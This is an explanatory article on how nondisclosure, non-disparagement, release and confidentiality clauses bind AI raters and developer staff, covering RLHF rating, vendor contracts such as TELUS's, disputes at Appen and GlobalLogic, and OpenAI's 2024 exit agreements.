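# Confidentiality agreements binding AI annotation workers and developer staff

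## Who judges a model's answers in training, and which contracts bind them

Confidentiality agreements in the AI industry are contracts that limit what people who help make an AI model may tell outsiders. They bind both annotation workers and developer staff. Annotation workers, or raters, are paid to write, label or compare examples that a company uses to train or test a model. Developer staff are employees of the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and some of them write the rules that raters follow. Together, the two groups have a large say in whether a chatbot answers a question about a drug dose, how it handles a conspiracy theory and when it refuses a request. They also know things about the model that its users cannot observe, so their contracts affect how much the public can find out.

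### From a written rule to a model's behaviour

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Gemini, first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes two later stages in which people judge the model's answers. In the first, they supply labelled examples of right and wrong responses. In the second, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they rank responses to a given prompt.

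In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. Raters rank several answers by a criterion such as harmfulness. If more than one person ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, perhaps by majority vote. It then uses the results to build a second program, the reward model, which can score any answer. Last, it adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

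The reward model is what stretches a limited number of human choices over every question a user might ask. The usual assumption, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses either one is 50%. If one answer leads by two points, the chance that a rater chooses it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices. The formula does not include the raters' reasons.

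*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early version of the whole process, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, a supplier of annotation workers. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and selected applicants partly for agreeing with the researchers' rankings. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

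Some developers now have another model do part of the ranking in place of human raters, using written principles that staff choose. Coyne points out that such principles reflect more of the designers' own preferences than a minimal instruction like "avoid harmfulness" does.

### What one line in the guidelines can do

An invented case shows how much the wording can matter. A user writes that she has had headaches on most days for two months and has taken ibuprofen for nearly all of them. She asks what to do. Answer A explains that taking painkillers often can keep headaches going, describes how people cut down, and lists all but one of the warning signs that call for urgent care. Answer B tells her that only a doctor can assess a lasting headache and that she should make an appointment.

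The rater follows the rater guidelines, the written instructions on which answers to prefer, reject or flag. Under the guidelines in OpenAI's 2022 paper, raters should prefer the more truthful and harmless answer to the more helpful one for most tasks. The exception is when one answer is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is outside any "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice. Answer A is much more helpful and slightly less safe, but the question is medical, so the exception does not apply and the rater should choose B. If a staff member removed medical advice from the high-stakes domains, the same rater comparing the same answers should choose A. Over thousands of medical prompts, that change would reward the model for explaining instead of for sending people to the doctor.

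In practice, OpenAI used that text for its final evaluations. While collecting training data, it had raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so answer A would probably have won anyway. Someone who had seen only the evaluation rules would have assumed the opposite priority for training.

OpenAI's researchers also suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", so hedged answers scored well. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers did not test their explanation, and called for more study of how different instructions change a model.

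Better numbers exist for medical grading, though they come from testing rather than training. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, which physicians grade with rubrics. Each rubric consists of a criterion, a number of points to add or subtract, and a mark for whether the answer met the criterion (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such marks by 186 physicians. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the marks and the physician for only 2.4%, while most of the variation, 81.8%, was explained by neither. This fits the idea that the rule matters more than the person applying it, but it is weak evidence, since some criteria are harder to meet than others.

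The last step, training the model on the ratings, is the least reliable. Buyl and colleagues compared how human raters ranked a set of principles with how models trained on those raters' choices ranked them. On a dataset from Anthropic, two reward models ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the humans. The language models then trained with those reward models differed from the humans on 71% and 44% of the pairs. These were small open models in an academic experiment, and a large developer may do better. Still, a reader who obtained the guidelines would know what the developer intended, but would have to test the model to learn whether it behaves that way.

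### The chain from developer to rater

Developers rarely employ raters themselves. They buy the work from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI or GlobalLogic, which recruit and pay the workers and pass on the developer's rules as guidelines and training material. Vendors may in turn get workers from other firms. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, employs some of them directly and gets others from at least seven staffing firms. In 2025, AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, but they were not a random sample because the organisers reached them through social media and worker networks.

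The trade is large, and pay varies widely. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for lawyers, bankers and other professionals, while the median in the union's survey was $15.

Data workers often do not know who the customer is. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes job listings that identify a project only by a nickname. Privacy International cites Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI owned it, and who worked on projects with names like "Crab Generation". Outsiders also have difficulty tracing who supplies whom. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, had to conduct an investigation to map at least 30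 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

### What an outsider would need to know

In practice, raters and rule-writers are a model's overseers, because they decide which conduct to reward and which to discourage before the public uses it. The public chose neither group and sees only the answers that were preferred. Car buyers don't choose their cars' designers either, but they can usually get the results of an independent crash test.

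Coyne asks what standing raters could have. They might speak for the public if they were a random or representative sample of it and the developer agreed to be bound by their verdicts. InstructGPT's raters did not meet these conditions. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and that they did not claim to have found the right people to ask. In work from the same year, Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which left far more to the individual rater. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", where a company presents its model as reflecting other people's judgment while it keeps control of the result. An outsider would need answers to four questions to tell which of these is happening.

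1. Who rated? This covers the raters' countries, languages, expertise and pay, and how the company screened them.
2. Under which rules? The full text matters, with dates, and separately for training and for testing. Buyl and colleagues could not get a complete list of principles for either of the two public datasets they studied. They borrowed 21 principles from another project and had GPT-4o apply them. Measured that way, the principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs of answers. Where the principles did not conflict and at least one favoured an answer, raters still chose the other one in 14–29% of cases. Nobody can say whether those raters were careless or were following different instructions.
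3. How did the developer settle disagreements? Physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from the data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes the case for publishing each rater's judgments separately, so that others can study where they differ.
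4. Who changed the rules, when and why? One fact checker in the union's survey described three or four revisions of the instructions "back to back to back". In late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to pass on specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, and had them rate the parts they understood, a change Android Authority also covered.

This much disclosure is possible, at least for research data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that its 3,603 raters lived in five countries and that hourly rates ranged from $28 to $90, and it gives the exact wording of the instructions.

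No one person inside a company is likely to know all four answers. A rater has read the guidelines and remembers her own choices, but doesn't know how the developer combined them with other people's. The employee who edited the guidelines knows the reasons for the edits, but may never have met a rater. An outsider therefore needs both to be free to talk.

### Four kinds of clause

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person from sharing information that the contract defines as confidential. A rater who has signed one may not show a journalist the guidelines on medical questions, even if she thinks they are dangerous. Dias reports that data workers often have to sign an NDA when they accept a task. Such contracts usually exempt public information, so the duty normally ends for a document once the company publishes it.

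A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover opinions and facts that everybody knows. Suppose the developer puts its medical rule on its website, and a former employee bound by such a clause writes that the rule will get somebody hurt. She has broken her promise even though she revealed no secret. Truth is generally a defence against a defamation claim, but a non-disparagement clause can forbid even true criticism.

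The two clauses overlap less than people tend to assume, as four things the former employee might say make plain:

| Statement | Breaks an NDA? | Breaks a non-disparagement clause? |
|---|---|---|
| "The unpublished guidelines treat medicine as a high-stakes domain." | Yes | No |
| "The rule on the company's website is reckless." | No | Yes |
| "The unpublished guidelines let raters reward bad medical advice." | Yes | Yes |
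| "The company published its medical rule in May." | No | No |

An NDA restricts information, so a company can defend it as protection for trade secrets. The company cannot defend a non-disparagement clause the same way, because that clause restricts opinion and there is no secret to protect.

A person who signs a release of claims gives up the right to sue over past events, usually in return for money. The release is often part of a separation agreement, the contract a company offers a departing employee. Suppose the employee believes the company dismissed her for objecting to the medical rule, and she accepts three months' pay and signs a release. The release does not stop her from describing the dismissal, but she can no longer sue over it. She therefore also loses the chance that a court would order the company to hand over the emails in which managers discussed the rule.

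The remaining kind forbids the signatory to reveal the agreement's terms or, in its strictest form, that the agreement exists. If a reporter asks the former employee what she thinks of the company's medical answers, she may not criticise them or say that a contract prevents her, so the reporter cannot distinguish her from a former employee who has no complaint.

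## What annotation workers sign and how it is enforced

Of the four kinds of clause, raters are most likely to encounter the nondisclosure agreement. One vendor's version, TELUS Digital's *Contributor Services Agreement*, is publicly available online. It is an undated contract that freelance annotation workers accept electronically. TELUS supplies raters for Google's search engine and was among the four most common employers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The contract is only an example, since other vendors' terms may be milder or harsher. It has no non-disparagement clause, so a rater may criticize TELUS harshly as long as she supports the criticism with only public facts.

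### The terms of one contract

This contract defines confidential information as "any non-public information" that the rater receives from TELUS, its customers or its business partners. The examples it lists include rating procedures, rules, guidelines, training documents and anything the rater creates in the job. The rater who compared two answers about headaches therefore could not show anyone the line on high-stakes domains.

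Information stops being confidential if it becomes public, but only if it does so "without breach of any confidentiality obligation". If a rater leaked the guidelines to a newspaper and it printed them, the contract, read strictly, would still bar TELUS raters from discussing them, even though the public could.

A separate clause protects customers by barring the rater from disclosing their identities, or any information about the work she did, in any materials, including social media posts. Taken literally, that includes a CV. A worker for Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies people for Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that such agreements make it harder to find another job because applicants cannot describe what they did in their last one.

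The TELUS contract runs for twelve months and renews automatically each year until one side ends it. The duty of confidentiality continues after that, with no expiry date. Someone who rated search results for one summer would, on paper, have to keep the guidelines confidential for as long as they stay unpublished.

Whether the contract makes pay confidential is less clear. Its examples do not mention wages, but a fee offer is non-public information that TELUS gives the rater, so the general definition seems to cover it, and the contract has no exception for pay or working conditions. At least one TELUS worker has discussed both. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results in Missouri, gave AWU-CWA and TechEquity his full name, his hourly rate of $14 and an account of how he compares two versions of the search algorithm. Gill expected a rise in the state's minimum wage to affect his job,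 which suggests that he is an employee and may have signed a different agreement.

The contract also has no exception for family, therapists or unions. The rater needs written consent from TELUS to disclose confidential information to "any third party". She may consult her own lawyer about the agreement, but the clause does not specify whether she can show the lawyer confidential material. If a court or government agency orders her to disclose something, she may do so after giving TELUS ten days' written notice so that it can object. The contract does not provide for a rater who wants to approach an agency on her own initiative, though the law might still protect her.

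A TELUS rater who has nightmares after watching a violent video for a task can describe the nightmares to a therapist. Describing the video would break her contract as written, because the contract covers information TELUS gives her. A company probably would not sue over this, but the worker can't be sure. Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* quotes a content moderator in Colombia who described being unable to talk about such material in therapy "without fearing I'm violating the NDA".

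Raters in the United States also give up the right to sue TELUS in court for most purposes. They must take disputes to a single private arbitrator, and they must do so individually because the contract rules out class actions. Either side may still ask a court for a temporary order to protect its rights, but this exception probably helps the company more. A company that fears a leak wants an order at once, and the rater has already agreed in the contract that any breach would cause "irreparable harm", which a company seeking such an order normally has to show. A rater is more likely to want unpaid fees, which she must pursue through arbitration. HumanSignal's *Terms of Use*, which annotators accept by registering on that company's platform, also require arbitration.

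The financial terms also favor TELUS. The company limits its liability to a rater to her fees from the previous three months, so a rater who earned $300 a month could recover at most $900. She promises to cover any losses and legal costs that TELUS suffers because she broke the agreement, and the contract sets no limit on that sum, although it excludes indirect damages for both sides. She also promises, as far as the law allows, to cover the company's costs if a court decides that she was really an employee. This second promise bears on secrecy because the American right to discuss pay with colleagues belongs to employees. A freelancer who wanted to rely on that right might first have to prove that she was an employee, which could make her liable for those costs.

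Besides a confidentiality agreement, many raters sign a consent form before they see disturbing material. In the union's survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign one, and 11% said they would have lost their job if they had refused. A contractor for GlobalLogic recalled that signing was mandatory. Some raters therefore have little choice about what they sign.

Some of the pressure for nondisclosure agreements comes from companies higher up the supply chain. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, the investigation behind SOMO's map of suppliers, Silva found that Amazon's cloud business checks the cybersecurity of the annotation vendors it recommends and whether their employees sign NDAs. Silva found no sign that it checks working conditions.

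### Secrecy without a clause

Many raters know a project only by its nickname, which limits what they could reveal. TELUS offered people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage for a project called "Spoofy Doo", and Dias could not establish who wanted the videos. In another project in Dias's research, people in six countries were asked to film their passports, driving licences and gun licences. Americans received $25 and Brazilians $9, and neither group learned where the images would go.

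Developers' own projects can also have uninformative names. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal documents to describe people reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, which a user could not learn from the name "Project Lily". Some of those chats contain sensitive personal details, which is a sound reason to stop the readers from repeating them, but not a reason to keep users from knowing that the reading takes place.

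A quirk of Toloka, a platform for small paid tasks, let reporters from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) see which company had commissioned each task. One task asked workers to draw boxes around human bodies in a security-camera image of a girls' dance class. The customer was NTechLab, a Russian maker of facial recognition software. Drawing boxes is dull and seems harmless, so without the customer's name, workers had no reason to consider whether they wanted to do it. Tevian, another Russian facial recognition company, was also buying data on Toloka.

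*Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), a Bureau investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that American military agencies awarded contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020 to Appen, an Australian vendor with about a million workers. Three subcontracts from 2015 to 2017, worth $287,500 in total, were for language data for a "tactical language interpreter", and one of them mentioned the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that intercepts communications. Two other military contracts concerned Somali, including the sale of a database of recorded and transcribed telephone conversations for building speech recognition.

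Appen recruited Somali speakers in Kenya, where many Somalis live as refugees. One of them, whom the reporters call Ismail, worked from Kakuma, a refugee camp in north-west Kenya, transcribing Somali recordings between 2015 and 2018. He did not know who the customer was, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. He and his friends asked each other what the recordings were for. "Will", a former manager of Somali teams, knew that some of his projects were for military agencies but could not always find out why they wanted the data. Once he felt that he was "part of a war somewhere" and got no further answers.

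The headline was that gig workers had been helping the US military, but the evidence about any particular worker is weaker. Appen sold Somali transcriptions to the military, and someone must have made them, but the reporters could not connect tasks done by Ismail or any other named worker to a defence contract. They also found nothing to link the Somali contracts to the spy plane. Dias retells the story as one of African workers unknowingly aiding the military, without mentioning this missing evidence. Appen did not respond to the reporters, and one military unit answered their request for records with 720 blacked-out pages. The data was also for speech recognition, years before anyone rated a chatbot's answers for Appen. The method of withholding the customer's identity from workers does carry over to present-day rating work. Even if Ismail had breached any contract and told a journalist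 everything he knew, he could not have identified the customer.

### Who can punish a rater, and who can release her

None of the disputes below began with a vendor suing a rater for breach of confidence. Vendors have little need to sue, because they can stop sending tasks to a rater they suspect of a breach without first proving it in court. The TELUS contract, for example, sets no minimum amount of work, and either side may end it at any time by written notice.

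Suspension is common in annotation work and happens for many reasons. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, got a notice that he had violated community guidelines, and when he asked why, he received what looked like an automated reply. Three months later, a manager he had written to got him reinstated. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's task platform Mechanical Turk, said that the company explains little so as not to help scammers. That is a fair concern, but the lack of explanation leaves honest workers unable to tell what they did wrong. The survey did not cover how many suspensions followed a breach of confidentiality, and workers themselves might not know whether, for example, they lost their accounts because they had spoken to a reporter.

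Written permission would solve the problem if a rater knew whom to ask. Suppose Digitive employs a rater, GlobalLogic manages her, and her ratings go to Google. Digitive can release her from its own contract, but it may have no authority to release information that belongs to GlobalLogic or Google, and she may have no contract with either company through which to ask. Under the TELUS agreement, TELUS gives the consent but its customers may enforce the terms directly. A cautious rater would therefore want permission from both TELUS and the customer, but she doesn't know who the customer is when the project goes by a nickname.

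The companies at the top of the chain tend to refer such questions back to the companies below them. Appen's *Terms and Conditions* (2022) for its customers describe the workers as Appen's independent contractors and not the customer's staff. Google has likewise said that its vendors' employees are not its own. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects American employees' right to act together over working conditions, has not always agreed. In April 2026, according to the Alphabet Workers Union (2026), the board found that Google had broken the law by refusing to bargain over staff employed by the consultancy Accenture. The ruling concerned bargaining and did not settle who can release a rater from an NDA.

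### The Appen raters on Google's Bard

In 2023 Appen supplied raters for Google Search and for Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini. A group of them had been organising for better pay with the Alphabet Workers Union, and in January they won their first raise, from about $10 an hour to between $14 and $14.50. In May one of the group, Ed Stackhouse, warned in a letter to a Senate hearing on AI that the pace of work would make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product, according to a Guardian article reposted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

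On 31 May Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters by email. Michelle Curtis, one of the six, said the company cited "business conditions" while trying to hire more people and asking colleagues to work longer hours. Her account appears in Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), which announced the union's complaint to the NLRB on 14 June. In the complaint, the union accused Google and Appen, as joint employers, of retaliation, of forbidding the six to discuss their dismissal publicly and of threatening that a union might lead to lower wages.

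Nine days later, Appen told the six that they could have their jobs back, with back pay. According to Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023), the raters were sent a copy of an unsigned nondisclosure agreement minutes before the dismissals. The union does not explain whether they had signed it earlier. If they had not, it probably did not bind them, and sending it then looks more like a warning than an attempt to enforce a contract. This is the union's account of events, but the workers' return is undisputed, and NBC Philadelphia also reported it.

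In 2024, a year after the raise, Google ended a contract that had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. Silva reports that Google told the Guardian it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The union called the effect on subcontracted workers devastating. Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, and nobody outside the company knows how many raters lost work. Dias links Google's decision to the raise, but the only evidence for that is the order of events. A vendor's managers could still reasonably conclude that outspoken raters are bad for business, whatever Google's motive was.

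The case page, NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023), still listed the complaint as open in April 2025, almost two years after the reinstatement. The union filed another complaint in January 2024, this time over "coercive rules", which NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as joint employers* (2024) does not identify. That case was open in February 2025.

### The GlobalLogic raters on Gemini

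After Appen, the best-documented dispute is at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. According to the union, GlobalLogic managed about 1,800 people who rated, labelled and trained for Google's AI products in early 2025. Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that Ricardo Levario, who led a team of "super-raters" there, circulated a union survey about pay, benefits and working conditions. GlobalLogic then introduced a policy for its online "social spaces" that, according to the union's complaint, banned talk of wages but allowed other subjects unrelated to work. Levario said that managers deleted posts about working conditions and, in February 2025, fired him for breaking the new rule.

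The union supplied a recording in which a manager encouraged staff to share memes and jokes in the channels but said money, days off and benefits were "more of a one-on-one thing". The recording supports the claim that managers discouraged workers from discussing these subjects, but it does not establish why Levario lost his job. GlobalLogic had no immediate comment. A Google spokesperson said that the raters were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. Google also said that it expects suppliers to treat workers fairly and audits them against its code of conduct.

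Levario had asked co-workers what they earned. He had not shown the guidelines to a journalist or told a competitor about Gemini. An NDA keeps information from outsiders, but if the union is right, the GlobalLogic rule kept raters from sharing information with one another. Appen's terms are somewhat similar. According to Dias, they tell workers not to join outside groups or chats to discuss confidential information. For people who work alone at home and often don't know their colleagues, those chats may be the only place to find out that others have the same problem.

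More dismissals followed. In September 2025, Silva notes, media reported that GlobalLogic had fired workers on Gemini and on Google's AI-generated search features after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. Three cases against the company have reached the labor board, none with a published outcome:

| Filed | Who brought it | Allegation | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, amended in May | Alphabet Workers Union | Retaliation and coercive rules | Open in December 2025 |
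| May 2025 | Alphabet Workers Union | Unlawful discharge | Open in April 2026 |
| December 2025 | An individual | Retaliation and coercive rules | Open in November 2026 |

The NLRB case pages, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), a second page with the same title, and *Global Logic Inc* (2025), list only the type of allegation, so they do not confirm either side's account. An open case is not a finding against GlobalLogic. If the board upholds a complaint, it can order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages. A rater who earns $15 an hour has to find other work long before any such order, and her former colleagues see that she lost her job for speaking up.

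### What data workers report, and what they want to change

The AWU-CWA and TechEquity report is the fullest account of American raters' conditions. Its organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, circulated it between April and July 2025, and then interviewed 15 respondents by video for about an hour each. Workers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages are best read as describing only the people who replied. The union also has an interest in the result, and the report is inconsistent in places, giving the share of independent contractors as 23% on one page and 19% on another.

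The respondents were mostly poor and insecure. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year, and a quarter of the sample relied on public assistance. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Half found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% very unclear. These conditions produce much of the silence an NDA is meant to secure, because people who are short of money and don't know what might get them suspended have good reason to keep quiet about anything that could be a violation.

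The report does not include the number of respondents who had signed an NDA or a test of whether NDAs kept people from answering. They may have, since one respondent in ten would not name an employer, even to a union, and most of the people quoted in the report stay anonymous for fear of retaliation.

The workers' disclosures bear directly on the quality of the models. More than half of those with a target time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. A fifth said that several times a day they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. An evaluator for Cynet, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, said a model gave completely false advice when it recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super-rater, said raters were instructed to ask Gemini when they did not know something, so Google's model was helping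 to grade Google's models. Outsiders could have found the ginkgo answer by testing the chatbot, but they could hardly have learned of the instruction to ask Gemini without an insider like Lauzon disclosing it.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity want workers to be free to raise problems in public without fear of breaching an NDA. They also want clear standards, an independent appeal against suspensions, and shared legal responsibility for developers and vendors as employers. The appeal and the shared responsibility would affect secrecy even if every NDA stayed in force, because a vendor would have to give reasons for closing an account and a rater would know that the developer was also responsible for her treatment.

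Workers in Kenya have made similar demands through the Data Labelers Association, which they founded in 2025. It campaigns for better pay and benefits, mental health services and an end to what Black Agenda Report calls "draconian" nondisclosure agreements. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes the members' work as the underpaid labour behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots. The association's secretary general used to work on sex chatbots, as the human writing behind an AI companion.

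Its president, Joan Kinyua, wants companies to tell workers who the customer is and what the work is for. She told the Bureau's reporters that a worker may discover afterwards that a project endangered other people or went against her own morals, and will then go on blaming herself. This request is separate from the one about NDAs, and neither would be enough alone. Without an NDA, Ismail still could not have named the customer, because he didn't know who it was. If Appen had told him but bound him to terms like those of TELUS, he could have turned the work down, but he could not have told anyone outside why.

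## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

A rater who breaks an NDA mostly risks losing future work, but until May 2024 an employee who left OpenAI risked losing pay she had already earned. To keep her vested equity, the share in the company's value that she had built up by working there, she had to sign a separation agreement containing all four kinds of clause. It required her to keep OpenAI's secrets, refrain from criticising the company, give up the right to sue and keep the agreement's terms to herself. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed this on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Five days later Vox published her second article with copies of documents that former employees had given her.

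### What an OpenAI employee owned

In 2024 OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. Its employees held units in holding companies called Aestas, and the units gave them a claim on part of OpenAI's profits. According to Vox, equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract between one of the holding companies and its members, sets the default timetable for earning the units. A quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Someone who left after exactly two years had earned half of her grant and lost the other half. Start-ups commonly use this schedule, and employees tended to assume that vested units were as safe as salary they had already been paid.

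Members could not transfer units without the company's consent, so in practice they had to wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy units from staff at a set price, to sell them. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) lists three such offers up to June 2024. The first was in mid-2021, the next in spring 2023, and the latest ran from November 2023 to March 2024. An employee share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

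### Sixty days to sign

The threat to vested units appears about fifty pages into the Aestas agreement. A departing member's units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero", effective the day she left, unless she delivers "a general release of claims" within 60 days.

OpenAI repeated this requirement when employees resigned. Its exit letter (OpenAI, 2024) stated that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Diane Yoon, the vice-president for staff, and Jason Kwon, listed there as general counsel, signed the letter.

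The Aestas rule requires only a release of claims and does not mention criticism or secrecy. The document OpenAI went on to demand was titled "General Release", but it also contained a non-disparagement clause and a duty to keep the terms confidential. A departing employee could have argued that a release without those additions was enough to keep her units. She would have been risking her savings on that argument, against a company that also decided when she could sell.

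OpenAI's release offered the departing employee nothing new for signing, only that she "will retain" the units she had already vested. People who leave a company usually receive money for signing a release. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### What the release forbade

The non-disparagement clause bars "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party. It protects OpenAI, its affiliates, officers, employees and equity holders, and has no end date. OpenAI made no matching promise not to disparage the employee.

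Piper described the agreement as a lifelong ban on criticism, but its wording is slightly narrower and covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A former employee who called the company's published rule on medical answers reckless could argue that she had meant to protect patients. However, she would have to persuade a private arbitrator in San Francisco, and if she lost, she would normally have to pay both sides' lawyers. Most people would have read the clause as Piper did and not criticized the company.

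The document made exceptions for obeying a court order and exercising labour rights that no contract can remove. It also allowed the employee to give information to a government agency, but she waived any money that might result. A later complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission cited this waiver.

Another clause required her to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser, spouse or partner, parents and children, but she was liable if any of them told someone else. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The clause covers only the terms and the settlement amount, however, so she may have been free to say that she had signed some papers when she left. She would have breached it by saying that she had promised not to criticise OpenAI, because that promise was one of the terms, and a journalist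 or a colleague about to resign would have needed to know about it.

An employee who signed could still lose her equity. If OpenAI established a breach, even years later, it could recover the units, legal costs and uncapped damages. She also had to declare that she had signed "without any duress".

### Seven days, and then a different threat

The Aestas agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself became void if they did not sign it within seven. Vox reviewed two cases in which employees sought more time. One asked for another week to study the papers, and a company representative answered that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". The other asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Seven days left little time to find an employment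 lawyer to review a dense contract with millions of dollars at stake.

One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different warning. If he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company arranged.

Suppose his units were worth $2 million at the last tender price. Under the new threat he would still own all of them, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing from him. But he could not sell them in a tender offer or transfer them to anyone without the company's consent. He would get no money from them unless OpenAI paid out profits, listed its shares or changed its mind.

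Vox found clauses in the Aestas documents that also gave OpenAI full discretion over who could take part in a tender offer and whether a person it dismissed kept any vested units. CNBC found another that let the company buy out a former employee at any time for "fair market value". This alarmed people who had told the tax authorities, each time they received units, that the fair market value was $0. A unit's value can change in the years after it is granted, and OpenAI said it had never made anyone sell for nothing. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over buying back equity. That may well be true of the buy-out clause, but it does not cover making vested equity depend on a promise to stay silent.

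### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024. TIME puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. He roughly estimated that it made up 85% of his family's net worth.

If he had signed, he would have kept the units and could have sold them at a later tender offer. But he could not safely have said in public that he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally more capable than people. He refused so that he could still say this, although he expected to lose the money.

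Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could not reveal everything he knew. But refusing to sign the exit agreement left him free to give his opinion and to confirm that the company had put the choice to him. The second probably mattered more in the short run. Someone who had signed could not have told Piper about the terms without breaking them, but Kokotajlo could confirm under his own name that he had turned down a large sum to avoid signing.

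Piper wrote that he "had to surrender" the equity. More precisely, he had accepted its loss, since he had resigned in April and his 60 days were still running when her article appeared. OpenAI then promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not the person had signed, so he seems to have kept his, though he could not have known that he would when he made the decision.

Still free to speak, he signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June, which asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. In August he told Fortune that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months, as Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI*. OpenAI's release lists "staffing" as an example of proprietary information, so a former colleague who had signed it and gave a reporter the same figure would have risked breaking its confidentiality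 clause, and perhaps its non-disparagement clause too.

### The week in May 2024

Piper's first article appeared on Friday 17 May. OpenAI had not answered her by then, but a spokesperson later sent a statement saying that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

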